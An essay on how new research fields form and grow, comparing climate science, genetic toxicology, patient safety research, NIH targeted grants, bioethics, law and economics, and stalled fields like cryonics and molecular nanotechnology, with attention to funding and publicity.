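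After the war, the American armed forces paid for research on almost everything about the oceans and the atmosphere because they expected to operate in both. Weart's *Government* (American Institute of Physics, 2026) describes how this money supported climate research by accident. For example, the armed forces needed to know how infrared rays pass through air, partly to design heat-seeking missiles. The physicist Gilbert Plass worked on this problem and became curious about an old, discredited theory that carbon dioxide had caused the ice ages. He calculated how much infrared radiation the gas absorbs, at first as a sideline, and wrote up his results in the evenings after taking a job at an aircraft company. His work helped revive the theory of greenhouse warming.

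The officers who funded Plass had no plan to create climate science, unlike Warren Weaver, who had chosen projects at the Rockefeller Foundation to change biology. Frickel and Gross are right that resources mattered in this case, but they came before any movement existed to ask for them.

### The carbon dioxide record and computer models

Roger Revelle, a respected oceanographer, gave one of the first influential warnings about climate change. In the mid-1950s his research convinced him that the oceans would probably not absorb all the carbon dioxide industry was producing. He told officials and journalists before publishing the result, and later testified to Congress that severe climate shocks might follow within a century.

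Revelle was also seeking money for the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide research programme. A small part of its American budget paid for Charles David Keeling to measure carbon dioxide in the air, and he found that the level rose year after year. Scientists from different disciplines now had a single, reliable quantity to explain. But funding for the record was precarious, and in 1963 Keeling and a few other experts had to ask the government to keep it going. They warned that carbon dioxide might double over the next century and raise temperatures by about 4°C.

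Computer modelling brought researchers from different disciplines into closer contact. The mathematician John von Neumann had begun computing the weather with military support, and told the navy that the work might eventually show how to change a region's climate deliberately. In 1960 Congress set up the National Center for Atmospheric Research, with 14 universities as its first members. Climate modelling had its own line in the centre's budget from the start, so modellers did not have to justify each expensive project from scratch.

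Modellers of the global climate needed data on oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation from other specialists, who could check their own findings against the models. Weart thinks this need did more than anything else to bring the separate groups together. In one project, begun at the University of Wisconsin in the late 1970s, modellers tried to reproduce past climates that other researchers had reconstructed from fossil pollen and similar evidence. Whenever a model and a reconstruction disagreed, one group or the other had to recheck its work. Some of the participants spent most of their careers on the project.

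Collaboration also made it less risky for researchers' careers to take part. Jack Eddy, a solar physicist who took up climate research in the 1970s, said of entering a new field, "Your degree means nothing and your name is not recognized." Stephen Schneider's institute director warned him that interdisciplinary work would hurt his career, and Schneider later said that he founded the journal *Climatic Change* in 1977 partly to spite him. But an expert on glaciers could contribute to a climate project while staying in the same field, with the same colleagues and journals. Hill and colleagues' pivot penalty should be smaller for someone who applies old skills to a new question than for someone who must learn a new discipline.

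Climate science grew large over decades without many of the usual signs of a discipline. Its researchers still trained and found jobs mainly in meteorology, oceanography and similar subjects, so it had not yet reached the last of Mullins's stages, in which a field has its own training and jobs. No professional society took its name from the subject, and the term "climate scientist" began to appear in books only around 2000.

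### The campaign for a climate programme

Scientists tried to win money specifically for climate research. Hart and Victor studied American policy on carbon cycle research and atmospheric modeling from 1957 to the aftermath of a 1972 United Nations environmental conference. They found that leading scientists changed their political strategy mainly because of events outside science, and less because of new findings. At different times, the scientists defended their professional autonomy, linked their work to weather modification and adopted the language of environmentalism.

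Weather modification mostly meant attempts to make rain, which interested both farmers and generals. By the early 1970s the National Science Foundation, the main American funder of basic research, was spending almost as much on it as on the rest of atmospheric science. Some researchers therefore described greenhouse warming as "inadvertent climate modification", hoping to get a share of that money. This is the kind of framing Frickel and Gross have in mind, but in *Strategies of Research Policy Advocacy*, Hart judged that none of the scientists' strategies had been particularly successful and that others might have worked better.

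The budgets support this view. According to Weart, federal funding for meteorological research grew sixfold after inflation between 1958 and 1967, but rose barely faster than prices for the next two decades. Research on climate change received only a few per cent of this money in the mid-1960s. In 1978 Congress passed a National Climate Program Act, but the office it created had little authority and a budget of a few million dollars. The Reagan administration then tried to cut research on carbon dioxide. When a study of rising temperatures by the NASA scientist James Hansen reached the front page of the *New York Times*, the Department of Energy withdrew money it had promised him, and he had to lay off five people.

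### How much growth came before the public alarm

Climate change first attracted wide public attention in the early 1970s, after droughts caused famines in several parts of the world. Yet the number of papers published on it each year stopped growing between 1970 and 1975. Concern became much stronger in the summer of 1988, when the United States had record heat and drought and the climate scientist James Hansen told reporters that the greenhouse effect had arrived.

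Weart cites counts of 76 papers in 1975 and 447 in 1997, which is growth of about 8% a year, and describes the growth as fairly smooth. If the rate was constant, annual output had almost tripled by 1988, so the field was growing well before the summer of that year, although public funding was poor. By 1980 nearly all experts agreed that dangerous warming was at least a serious possibility.

The growth of climate change research may have accelerated. *The growth of climate change science* (Stanhill, 2001) found that the literature doubled every 11 years. *Climate Change Research in View of Bibliometrics* (Haunschild, Bornmann and Marx, 2016) identified 222,060 papers from 1980 to 2014 and found that annual output doubled every five or six years. Annual output rose tenfold between 1991 and 2010, while the total for all subjects in the same database only doubled.

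Haunschild and colleagues suggest that reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988, may have caused the rapid growth. They found a faster rate than Stanhill did, which fits this explanation, but the two studies counted different things. Stanhill used a single journal of meteorological abstracts, while Haunschild and colleagues searched much more widely and included work in engineering and the social sciences. Their search also missed many papers from before 1991, because the database has no abstracts from those years. This gap makes the number of papers leap between 1990 and 1991, which could be mistaken for a response to the alarm of 1988.

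The reference lists in the IPCC's own reports also grew quickly. Carbon Brief's *Introducing Project Cosmos* counted 2,315 references in the first round of reports and 82,523 in the sixth. The growth partly reflects how much the IPCC wrote, since the count includes its special reports and counts a paper again for each chapter that cites it.

Estimates of the number of researchers are rougher, but they suggest that most people arrived after 1988:

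| Period | Weart's estimates |
|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | Hardly 100 able and consistently dedicated scientists |
| 1980s | A few hundred working full time on the physical science |
| About 2000 | Well over 1,000, including those studying the effects of warming |
| 2015 | About 4,000 members of the climate-science community |

The definition becomes broader down the table, so some of the increase comes from counting more kinds of people, but the difference is still large. A few hundred specialists had established the basic case for concern before most of the public took an interest, and many more joined them afterwards. The evidence cannot separate the effects of public concern, the IPCC and better funding on these later arrivals, because all three grew at about the same time.

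### Geneticists and chemical mutagens

Genetic toxicology, the study of how chemicals and other agents damage genes, formed much faster. In the 1940s, Charlotte Auerbach and J. M. Robson showed that mustard gas causes mutations in fruit flies. For the next two decades, geneticists used chemicals that cause mutations mostly to produce mutants for experiments.

In the late 1960s a small group of biologists began to worry that chemical mutagens, which cause genetic mutations, could be an environmental threat, possibly a global one. A mutation in a sperm or egg cell can pass to later generations, so the harm might not show up for a long time. In *Chemical Consequences*, Frickel describes the people who acted on this worry as both scientists and activists. They presented mutagens as an environmental problem, worked through existing research networks, recruited scientists and politicians, and raised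 money.

The Environmental Mutagen Society, founded in 1969, gave geneticists, toxicologists and government scientists somewhere to meet. One of its leaders, Alexander Hollaender, had built up a large biology division at Oak Ridge, a government laboratory in Tennessee, and was well placed to find money and people. Oak Ridge also housed the Environmental Mutagen Information Center, which collected and indexed research on chemical mutagens. A newcomer could use it to find out whether anyone had tested a particular chemical, without searching the journals of several disciplines.

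Researchers also needed tests that different laboratories could repeat. The biochemist Bruce Ames developed the best-known one in the early 1970s. It uses *Salmonella* bacteria with a mutation that stops them making histidine, a nutrient they need. When researchers spread the bacteria on a dish with almost no histidine, only those that mutate back to making it can keep growing and form colonies. If 20 colonies appear on an untreated dish and 200 on a dish with a suspect chemical, the chemical has probably caused mutations. Researchers usually add liver extract, because the liver can turn a harmless substance into a mutagen.

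Ames sent the bacteria to other laboratories, which could then compare their results. Like Delbrück's phage counts, the test was cheap and quick, and it gave a numerical answer to a difficult question. It was also an easy way for microbiologists who had never worked on toxic chemicals to start.

Allen (2005), reviewing Frickel's book, writes that the field arose from combining genetics and radiation biology. Many radiation biologists had already spent years measuring mutations and considering the risks of exposure. They could apply much of this knowledge to chemicals, just as radar scientists could use their receivers for astronomy. This may be one reason the field formed quickly.

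Genetic toxicology meets all four of Frickel and Gross's conditions. It had prominent supporters, money, meeting places and a framing that suited geneticists. But it is a poor test of their theory, because Frickel published his history of the field the year before the theory appeared and probably had the case in mind. Allen also says that new money, new laboratories, environmental activism and government interest helped the founders. With so many favourable conditions at once, a single case cannot show which ones the field needed.

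A field's success does not prove that its founders judged the danger correctly. According to the podcast Distillations, Ames's test made him a hero of the environmental movement, but he later argued that people's fears about chemicals were overblown. Genetic toxicology continued after he changed his mind. Once a field has tests, jobs and a professional society, it can continue even if its members disagree about how serious the original problem was.

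### A report on medical errors

Doctors were slower to study medical errors, although some specialists started early. *The impact of "To Err Is Human" on patient safety in anesthesiology* traces safety research in anaesthesia to a 1978 study. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, anaesthetists also drew on growing research into why people make mistakes when operating complex systems. In 1991 the Harvard Medical Practice Study provided evidence that errors killed many hospital patients. But the Society of Hospital Medicine (2009) recalled that early advocates had barely increased public and professional attention to the problem.

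In late 1999 the Institute of Medicine, a body that advised the American government, published *To Err Is Human*. It estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. The higher figure is roughly the death toll of a jumbo jet crashing every day. The report mostly summarised existing research, so its effect is some evidence that publicity can help a neglected problem.

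Henry Stelfox and colleagues measured this effect with an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before an event and then checks whether the level or the slope changed afterwards. They compared the five years before November 1999 with the five years after. Reviewers who did not know the study's hypotheses read the titles and abstracts of 12,416 articles from MEDLINE, the biomedical database, and kept those mainly about patient safety or medical errors. The team also searched for federal research awards on the subject.

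| Average rate | Before the report | After the report |
|---|---|---|
| Patient safety articles per 100,000 in MEDLINE | 59 | 164 |
| Original research articles per 100,000 in MEDLINE | 24 | 41 |
| Patient safety awards per 100,000 federal biomedical awards | 5 | 141 |

The averages overstate the report's effect, because the rate of patient safety articles was already rising by 3% a quarter. If that had continued for another five years, the average would have reached about 107 (59 × 1.03²⁰) without the report. The earlier trend could account for nearly half of the rise from 59 to 164. Stelfox and colleagues allowed for this trend and still found an immediate jump of 64%, which is good evidence that the report led people to write more about patient safety.

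The report had less effect on original research. The rate of original research was also growing by 3% a quarter beforehand, and the same calculation gives an average rate of about 43 after the report, slightly more than the 41 that Stelfox and colleagues found. The rate fell by 21% after the report, then grew by about 5% a quarter. At that pace, it would have taken three years to return to its earlier trend and would have been about a sixth above it after five. The evidence that growth had sped up was borderline.

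Most of the extra articles were editorials, letters, reviews, news items and other pieces that were not original research, whose combined rate rose from 35 to 123. Research takes longer than writing an editorial, so five years may have been too short to see the full effect. Research also needs money. Congress provided $50 million a year for patient safety research, and awards did not increase significantly until the 2001 financial year, when the rate rose by 569%. This is consistent with the report persuading politicians to provide money, which researchers then applied for. If so, publicity without funding might have produced mostly opinion pieces and little research.

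Stelfox and colleagues did not claim to have shown cause and effect. Other things happened at about the same time, including a British report on learning from errors in June 2000. The study adjusted for the growth of MEDLINE, but it did not follow a similar medical topic that had no famous report, which would have helped rule out other causes. The earlier trend in awards is especially uncertain, because a rate of five per 100,000 is only about 18 awards in five years. The study counted articles and awards, so its results do not show whether new people had entered the field or existing researchers had written more.

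Later counts suggest the interest lasted. *First, Do No Harm (Gone Wrong)* identified 12,415 publications on medical errors. Their number grew slowly until 1999 and exponentially from 2000 to 2010. Growth since then has been steady, but faster than before 1999. In *20 years after To Err Is Human* (2022), St.Pierre, Grawe and colleagues found 20,494 documents from 2000 to 2019 that cited the report. Many of the researchers who cited it may have done so once in an introduction and never worked on safety again. Critics also argued that attention to accidental deaths was diverting resources from other ways of improving care. Stelfox and colleagues could not say whether patients had become safer.

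### What came first

The three fields had several things in common, but not in the same order:

| | Climate change | Chemical mutagens | Medical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something to measure | Carbon dioxide record from the late 1950s | Mutations in flies and microbes from the 1940s | Estimates of harm to patients by 1991 |
| Warning from insiders | Revelle in the 1950s | Biologists in the late 1960s | Anaesthetists and others from the late 1970s |
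| Public shock | Droughts in the early 1970s, then the summer of 1988 | No single event, but growing environmental concern | The 1999 report |
| Money | Military and geophysical grants from the 1940s, mostly for other purposes | New funds and laboratories as the field formed | Large increase in awards from 2001 |

In each field, researchers could measure part of the danger before the field became large. This fits Hamming's view that scientists take up an important problem once they have a reasonable way to attack it. A measurement also gives people from other disciplines something definite to do. But measurement did not guarantee rapid growth. Climate research was still small in 1988, when Keeling's record was 30 years old, and the Harvard study came out eight years before *To Err Is Human*.

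Warnings from respected insiders, like those leading AI scientists have since given about their own field, also had mixed results. Geneticists founded a society within a few years of warning about chemical mutagens, while those who warned about climate change and medical errors waited much longer for a large response. The geneticists had an advantage because many of their colleagues already had the necessary skills and needed little new equipment. Climate researchers needed satellites, ships and computers, and patient safety researchers needed doctors to admit mistakes that might lead to lawsuits.

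In both climate science and patient safety, public shocks came after the subject already had evidence and a few committed researchers, which may be why the attention they brought produced lasting work. The shock can be a report as well as a disaster. St.Pierre and colleagues point out that the study of nuclear, chemical, shipping and aviation accidents contributed much to modern safety science, whereas in medicine a single report had a comparable role.

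Of the steps in the sequence, funding varied most in its timing. It came early in climate science, while the field was forming in genetic toxicology, and after the main publicity in patient safety. The amount may matter less than whether researchers can spend it on the problem. Military grants helped Plass because they left him free to study a question his sponsors had not asked, and the $50 million for patient safety helped because Congress had set it aside for a subject most medical funders had ignored.

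### Movements that left no field behind

Successful fields are over-represented in histories like these. All three fields had enough members and publications for later study, while a warning that faded after two conferences may have left only a few forgotten papers. This can make a common feature look like a cause of success. Suppose 20 groups of scientists warn about 20 dangers, every group has an eminent supporter, and only four groups build a lasting field. A historian who studies those four will find an eminent supporter each time, even though the other 16 groups had one too.

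Frickel and Gross drew on successful movements and some unsuccessful ones, but chosen examples cannot show how often movements with a given advantage succeed. Frickel told Muehlhauser that researchers can learn little from case studies alone about the broader conditions that help or hinder movements, and that he wanted more comparisons between disciplines, countries and periods. He had noticed, for example, that several new social sciences appeared in the 1930s and that universities created many new degree programmes, such as women's studies, in the 1970s.

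He had not yet found a systematic way to identify movements, but thought publication records might help. Those records have a weaker form of the same bias, because a movement that failed early may have had no journal and no agreed name, which would make its papers hard to search for.

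## What money can do: targeted grants, new institutes and failed attempts

Federal awards for patient safety research rose sharply when Congress set aside money for it. The number of awards does not measure how far the winners had moved from their earlier work, or how much money it took to move them. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020), an economist at Harvard, estimated the funding needed to redirect biomedical scientists and concluded that even a small change of direction takes a substantial amount.

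### Calls for neglected research

The NIH offers research money in two main ways. In open competitions, scientists can propose almost any project that might improve health. In a request for applications, the agency names a subject and sets money aside for it. It used one such request to seek new technologies for studying the microbes that live in and on the human body.

NIH staff told Myers that they use these calls largely to fill "portfolio gaps", areas in which the agency has no active grants. Thomas Insel, while director of the National Institute of Mental Health, said one of their purposes was to open up relatively neglected fields. Congress also influences the calls by regularly asking for research on particular diseases, but a call rarely covers just one. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, for example, Congress asked for work on the virus, and the NIH included a Zika vaccine in a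 call that also covered many other viruses and drug-resistant bacteria.

If the NIH issued calls on fashionable subjects, the estimate would overstate the money's effect by counting scientists who would have moved to those subjects anyway. Myers (2024) reports in a set of lecture slides, *The Economics of Science*, that the calls do not appear to target such subjects.

To measure how far a scientist would have to move, Myers compared the text of each call with the scientist's earlier publications. He used the National Library of Medicine's method for finding related articles. It gives more weight to rare terms, so two documents that both mention Zika score higher than two that both mention patients. Other things being equal, a shared term that is 100 times rarer adds 100 times as much to the score.

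Hill and colleagues measured pivots in published or posted papers, so they missed pivots that didn't lead to a paper. Myers's data included both successful and unsuccessful grant applicants.

### The price of a small change of direction

Myers's data contained about 20 million pairs, each made up of one scientist and one call. The average chance that a given scientist applied to a given call was about 1 in 1,800. He modelled it roughly like this:

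chance of applying = constant + a × similarity + b × funds − c × expected rivals

Here *a*, *b* and *c* measure how strongly scientists respond to each factor. If *a* is large compared with *b*, making up for a small loss of similarity takes a lot of extra money.

The model has to include the number of rivals each scientist expects because more money attracts more applicants. Some scientists stay away to avoid the competition, which can make them look indifferent to money. Nobody recorded how many rivals each scientist expected, so Myers estimated it. He predicted every scientist's chance of applying from similarity and funds, then added up the predictions for everyone else. In one version of the model, accounting for rivals raised the estimated effect of money by about 70%.

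Even in that version, a one-standard-deviation increase in similarity raised the chance of applying about four times as much as a one-standard-deviation increase in funds. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A call therefore mostly attracts the small group of scientists already doing very similar work.

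Myers estimated that a scientist would need about four times as much expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work. Expected funding is the chance of winning multiplied by the size of the award. In his lecture slides, he gives an elasticity of about 0.1, so a 10% increase in expected funding changes similarity by about 1%.

One standard deviation is not a large step. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be an unusually close next project, while developing a vaccine for a monkey relative of HIV would be about average in closeness. The scientist would need four times the expected funding to choose the average project over the close one, although both involve testing vaccines on monkeys. Moving to another discipline would be a far larger step,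 which Myers's estimate does not cover.

The average first-year award in his data was about $400,000, including overheads. With the same chance of winning, a fourfold increase would add $1.2 million a year. (An abstract of the paper that Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* quotes puts the increase at $1 million a year.) But a funder could also raise expected funding by improving the odds. Suppose that applicants to an ordinary competition have a 20% chance of winning:

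| Offer | Chance of winning | Award per year | Expected funding per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | 20% | $400,000 | $80,000 |
| Larger awards | 20% | $1,600,000 | $320,000 |
| Better odds | 80% | $400,000 | $320,000 |
| Some of each | 40% | $800,000 | $320,000 |

Someone who cares only about the average would find the last three offers equally attractive. A scientist whose laboratory will close without a grant would presumably prefer the better odds. Those odds also keep one laboratory from getting more money than it can use well.

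Biomedical scientists demand so much money partly because a single piece of laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000. Myers also mentions specialised knowledge, habits of thought and scientists' preferences about their work. His estimate combines all of these factors, so it does not show which of them a funder could reduce.

### What the extra money buys

Myers found that applications to targeted calls were further from the applicants' earlier work than open applications were, but they were more likely to win and brought larger awards. First-year awards were about 9% larger than those for open grants in the same area and year. Among scientists who had won both kinds, the difference was about 22%. This advantage suggests that changing direction is hard for scientists, because otherwise more of them would apply to the targeted calls until it disappeared.

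Everyone who wins a targeted grant gets this premium, including specialists who would have worked on the subject for less. The funder cannot easily tell these specialists from the people it had to persuade. Warren Weaver's critics saw the same difficulty in the Rockefeller programme, where applicants could claim an interest in whatever the foundation wanted.

Myers concluded that the more productive scientists who pursue targeted grants may more than offset the extra cost. He compared the publications of applicants who won with those of applicants who lost, and used features of the funding process to account for better proposals tending to win. Targeted grants led to at least as many publications as open grants, and he found no significant difference in the standing of the journals.

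Before the funding decision, applicants to both kinds of competition had published about 17 articles as first or last author. Afterwards, applicants to the targeted calls published 10.3 on average, and applicants to the open competitions published 9.0. These are simple averages that include unsuccessful applicants, so they do not measure the effect of a grant, but they make it less likely that the calls attracted mainly weak scientists looking for easier money. About 20% of applicants to the targeted calls were new investigators, compared with 26% in the open competitions.

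Scientists who won targeted grants also kept to their new direction afterwards, according to Myers's slides. This matters to a funder who wants a field to last, because a scientist who returns to their old subject when the money runs out adds only a few years of work. Myers limits his conclusions to the scale on which the NIH used these calls at the time. A much larger programme would run out of scientists in closely related fields and have to recruit from more distant ones, so getting each additional scientist to switch would probably cost more.

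Publications are also a poor measure of whether the funder chose a good subject. Coburn points out in *Why researchers change direction* that biomedical funders have mostly targeted particular diseases, and some diseases get more research money than others relative to the harm they cause. A well-designed call can therefore add to the imbalance if it targets a disease that already gets a disproportionate share.

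### Flexible money and the value of staying put

Scientists can also use money that isn't tied to a subject to change direction. Physics Today's *The promises and perils of a mid career pivot* describes the physicist Raizen, who left a field where he had funding, a reputation and many contacts. He moved to soft condensed matter and later to producing medical isotopes. Unrestricted money from his endowed chair allowed him to try new things, and his university contributed internal funds. He said he had not needed expensive new equipment, which would have been a barrier.

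Most scientists have no such chair. The NIH has awards that can help established researchers learn a new area, but an anonymous scientist in Good Science Project's *A Top Scientist's Ideas as to NIH* considers them far too small. They pay about $40,000, while the scientists they are meant to attract often hold grants worth a million. The scientist proposes substantial "field-shift" grants, whose winners would temporarily give up reviewing and supervising grants in their old field. Stepping back might also help that field, if Azoulay and colleagues are right that outsiders are reluctant to enter a field while a leading scientist is active in it. But flexible grants let scientists choose their new field, so a funder interested in one neglected problem might pay for many moves to other subjects.

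Easier movement is not always good for neglected research. Myers's slides discuss a 2011 model by the economist Daron Acemoglu, in which a scientist divides their time between a technology people want now and one they may want later. The scientist benefits from work on the later technology only if demand shifts to it before someone else overtakes them, but society benefits even if someone else builds on that work. Scientists therefore spend too little time on the later technology, and the shortfall grows as competition increases.

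The difficulty of switching subjects partly corrects this, because it keeps some people working on unfashionable ones. If the few hundred researchers who stayed with neural networks in the 1970s had all been able to move easily to whatever was popular, fewer people would have known the techniques when the field recovered. The same difficulty makes it expensive to bring scientists to a neglected problem, but it can also make those who come likely to stay.

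### Bioethics

Grants to individual scientists require people with suitable skills and employers willing to host them. A very young field may have neither, so some funders have paid for institutes, courses and fellowships instead. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) looked at how this had worked. He wrote it for the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving), a funder that wanted lessons for its own grants.

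His most thorough case is bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology. Until the 1960s, Americans generally treated doctors as the authorities on medical ethics. Then heart transplants and other new treatments raised difficult questions, and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment damaged trust in doctors' judgement. Most doctors had little interest in working on these problems.

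Muehlhauser relies particularly on the historian Robert Baker, who thinks American doctors left medical ethics without a clear authority. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association left doctors to interpret its ethical principles for themselves, so it had no authoritative position to offer when officials and judges wanted one. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics.

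Theologians, philosophers and lawyers moved into the gap, and foundations funded places for them to work. Willard Gaylin and Daniel Callahan founded the Hastings Center in 1969. Its early money came from John D. Rockefeller III, another private donor, the Rockefeller Foundation and the National Endowment for the Humanities, a government agency. The center hired researchers, ran workshops, hosted visiting scholars and started what became the field's leading journal.

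In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute, at Georgetown University. Within three years the Kennedy Institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. It built a research library so that newcomers could find the scattered literature in one place. Its early staff wrote the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* and much of the Belmont Report, which set out principles for research on human subjects.

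The timing helped because government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s, and bioethicists had already done enough work to be the obvious people to ask. By 1984, 84% of medical schools required a course in medical ethics or bioethics. Because the course was new, doctors had not written textbooks for it, and instructors used the bioethicists' book. The requirement gave the field teaching jobs and new students, which took it to the last of Mullins's stages.

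Muehlhauser estimates that foundations and other early funders spent $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and thinks they probably played a major role in transforming medical ethics. He leaves open whether the change was good. His estimate doesn't show how much it costs to create a field, because scandals, court cases and the silence of the medical association also contributed, and the foundations didn't pay for those.

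Baker's comparison with Europe supports the idea that the vacuum mattered. European hospitals had the same new treatments, but their medical societies kept their authority. In the Netherlands, for example, the doctors' association negotiated the rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities without giving bioethicists a major role. The comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of money, because it does not separate the effect of American grants from other differences between the countries.

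Muehlhauser's impression is that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its early funders. In another history he cites, Renée Fox and Judith Swazey consider it highly likely that the field would have been "stillborn" without money from foundations and federal agencies. This is believable for the institutes, which could not have hired anyone without a budget, but harder to accept for the whole subject, because courts and hospitals would still have wanted advice.

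The case also suggests why $10–20 million could achieve so much in bioethics, when Myers found that getting biomedical scientists to change topics is so expensive. A philosopher who took up bioethics needed no laboratory, could apply familiar methods of argument to new cases, and had hardly any established specialists to catch up with. The funders were also offering jobs in a profession that had few, and a job is worth more to many people than a larger grant is to someone who already runs a laboratory.

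### Law and economics

Law and economics applies economic reasoning to legal rules. An economist might ask whether making companies pay for accidents leads them to take better precautions. The field began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. One of its founders, Aaron Director, came to Chicago with money from the Volker Fund, a foundation that supported free-market thinkers.

Muehlhauser's account of this case follows *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), by the political scientist Steven Teles, which gives much of the credit to the legal scholar Henry Manne. Manne persuaded donors to pay for weeks-long seminars that taught economics to law professors. He also ran seminars that taught law to economists, founded the first law-school centre for law and economics, and taught economics to federal judges. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended one of his seminars.

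The seminars made the field easier to enter because a law professor could learn basic economics in a few weeks and then apply it to the cases they already taught. In the terms of Myers's model, Manne brought the subject closer to the professors' existing skills instead of offering them more money to switch. Myers's results suggest that this could be a better use of money, because scientists care so much about how similar a new subject is to their existing work. But he did not test this, and he measured similarity from past publications, which a course cannot change.

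Manne also set up the Olin fellowships, which paid for people trained in economics to take law degrees. Of 33 fellows, 16 found academic posts, mostly in law schools. That is a high rate for academic careers, but economists willing to start a law degree are already unusual, and some of the 16 might have become legal scholars without the fellowship.

There is less reason to worry that the fellows only displaced other law and economics scholars. If a law school with one vacancy hired an Olin fellow instead of a specialist in constitutional history, law and economics grew by one even though the faculty stayed the same size.

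In the early 1980s the conservative John M. Olin Foundation began funding programmes at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt they had to keep up. Between 1986 and 1989 Olin-funded programmes followed at Penn, Stanford, Berkeley, Virginia, Columbia, Duke, Georgetown and Toronto. Olin and other conservative foundations gave the field at least $4.45 million from 1985 to 1989, a small sum for so many universities. Rivalry between the schools helped persuade them to take part, whereas the scientists Myers studied would have wanted money.

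This could only work because the subject had become respectable enough for Yale to want it. The subject had also produced results quickly. Douglas Baird, later dean of the Chicago law school, recalled that doing great work was easy because scholars had hardly applied economics to whole areas of law. He said a major law review could accept an idea as little as four days after a scholar had it. Hamming would have said that these scholars had an attack, meaning a way to approach their problem. A donor who builds the same institutes around a problem that nobody knows how to approach should expect slower progress.

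Law and economics also had natural supporters. The field leaned to the right, though many of its scholars were not conservatives, and much of its support came from conservative donors who expected to like its conclusions. Muehlhauser argues that neoliberalism, the movement for free markets and limited government, similarly succeeded partly because its policies tended to benefit big business and the rich. He warns that its methods may not work as well for a cause without wealthy beneficiaries.

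### When conservative donors changed their strategy

The same movement had an expensive failure in the 1970s, when conservative donors spent millions of dollars on public-interest law firms to fight liberal groups in court. The donors organised the firms by region, which tied them to local businessmen, who dropped their principles whenever government intervention suited their companies. The firms mostly reacted to liberal lawsuits and won few cases that set important precedents.

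In 1980 Michael Horowitz identified these mistakes in a report for the Scaife Foundation. He argued that conservatives should compete for young lawyers at universities, organise by issue and invest in ideas that might take decades to have an effect. Many donors took his advice. A second group of firms, founded around 1990 on these principles, brought several major cases to the Supreme Court and won some.

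Comparing the two groups of firms is more useful than studying a single success, because the groups had similar donors and aims. But Reagan had appointed many conservative judges in the meantime, so a firm using the old strategy might also have won more cases in 1990 than in 1975. The firms were also trying to change the law, which is a different task from recruiting researchers.

Teles concludes that donors should make many different bets, watch the results and be willing to change course. They should not simply copy the organisations that conservatives built, because those suited that movement's particular weaknesses. He also warns against trying too directly to build a network. Professors and judges went to Manne's seminars because they found them stimulating, and they made contacts there as a by-product.

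### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology both had committed advocates and private donors for decades but stayed very small. Cryonics means preserving people at very low temperatures after medicine can no longer keep them alive, in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Its practitioners preserved only about 250 people in the half century after they began in the 1960s. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal to build "assemblers", tiny machines that would construct objects atom by atom. Its best-known advocate, Eric Drexler, popularised the idea in the 1980s. When the American government later spent heavily on nanotechnology, the money went mainly to more feasible work in chemistry and materials science, and the programme largely left Drexler out.

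Muehlhauser noticed that advocates of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology had antagonized scientists in similar ways. Both groups wrote for the public and courted journalists before they had done much technical work. They were also dismissive of the scientists closest to their fields, who were cryobiologists for cryonics and chemists for nanotechnology. These scientists resented seeing an unproven idea get more attention than their own research, and some wrongly suspected that the publicity was bringing in large amounts of money.

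The scientists responded with boundary work, meaning efforts to define who and what counts as legitimate science. According to the cryonicist Mike Darwin, cryobiologists repeatedly called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. The cryobiologists changed the rules of their professional society to keep cryonicists out, and passed over members associated with the practice. They also threatened to boycott the only company that supplied suitable storage vessels, and urged the California board that regulates funeral directors to investigate. Muehlhauser cautions that Darwin may be biased because he was on one side of the dispute.

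This kind of boundary work could easily stop a field from growing. Cryobiologists were the people best qualified to improve cryonics, but any who took an interest risked their standing among colleagues. The "reputation traps" Huw Price describes work the same way. Donors' money kept both fields going, but it could not give a young scientist a respectable place to publish or a good chance of another job.

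The fields may instead have stayed small because most scientists did not believe their central claims, a simpler explanation that Muehlhauser also gives. Nobody has revived a person from cryonic preservation or built a general-purpose assembler. A chemist who thinks assemblers cannot work has no reason to study them, even if Drexler's supporters are polite. The hostility may then have resulted from these doubts and had little effect of its own.

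A funder would act differently depending on which explanation is right. If boundary work was the main obstacle, more courtesy and some careful early experiments might have brought cryobiologists in, but if the claims were the problem, the same money would have produced a small field with no results. The evidence favours the second explanation, because it needs fewer assumptions and because doubts about feasibility would have kept scientists away in any case. Boundary work may still have had some effect, since hostility can discourage even the research that would settle whether an idea is feasible.

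Climate science gives another reason to doubt that early publicity is fatal. Roger Revelle told journalists and officials about the danger of carbon dioxide before publishing his result, and nobody campaigned to expel him. But Revelle was warning about his own subject, and publicity may do more harm when it comes from outsiders who also tell the experts they have been wasting their time.

### How much the case studies can prove

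Muehlhauser's main conclusion is that the obvious ways of building a field often work. When funders who want more academic research pay for workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships and centres, the field frequently grows. His cases are good evidence that these methods can work, but they cannot show how often, because he did not start from a list of attempts and count the outcomes.

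He chose cases largely because they seemed similar to research on the risks of advanced AI as it stood in mid-2016, the field where Open Philanthropy expected to apply the lessons, and because helpful histories were available. Both reasons are sensible for a funder with limited time, but historians tend to write books about movements that achieved something, so the second probably favors successes. The other studies listed in Open Philanthropy's *History of Philanthropy* (2022) also lean toward successes, with subjects such as the campaign for marriage equality and the fall in the price of HIV drugs.

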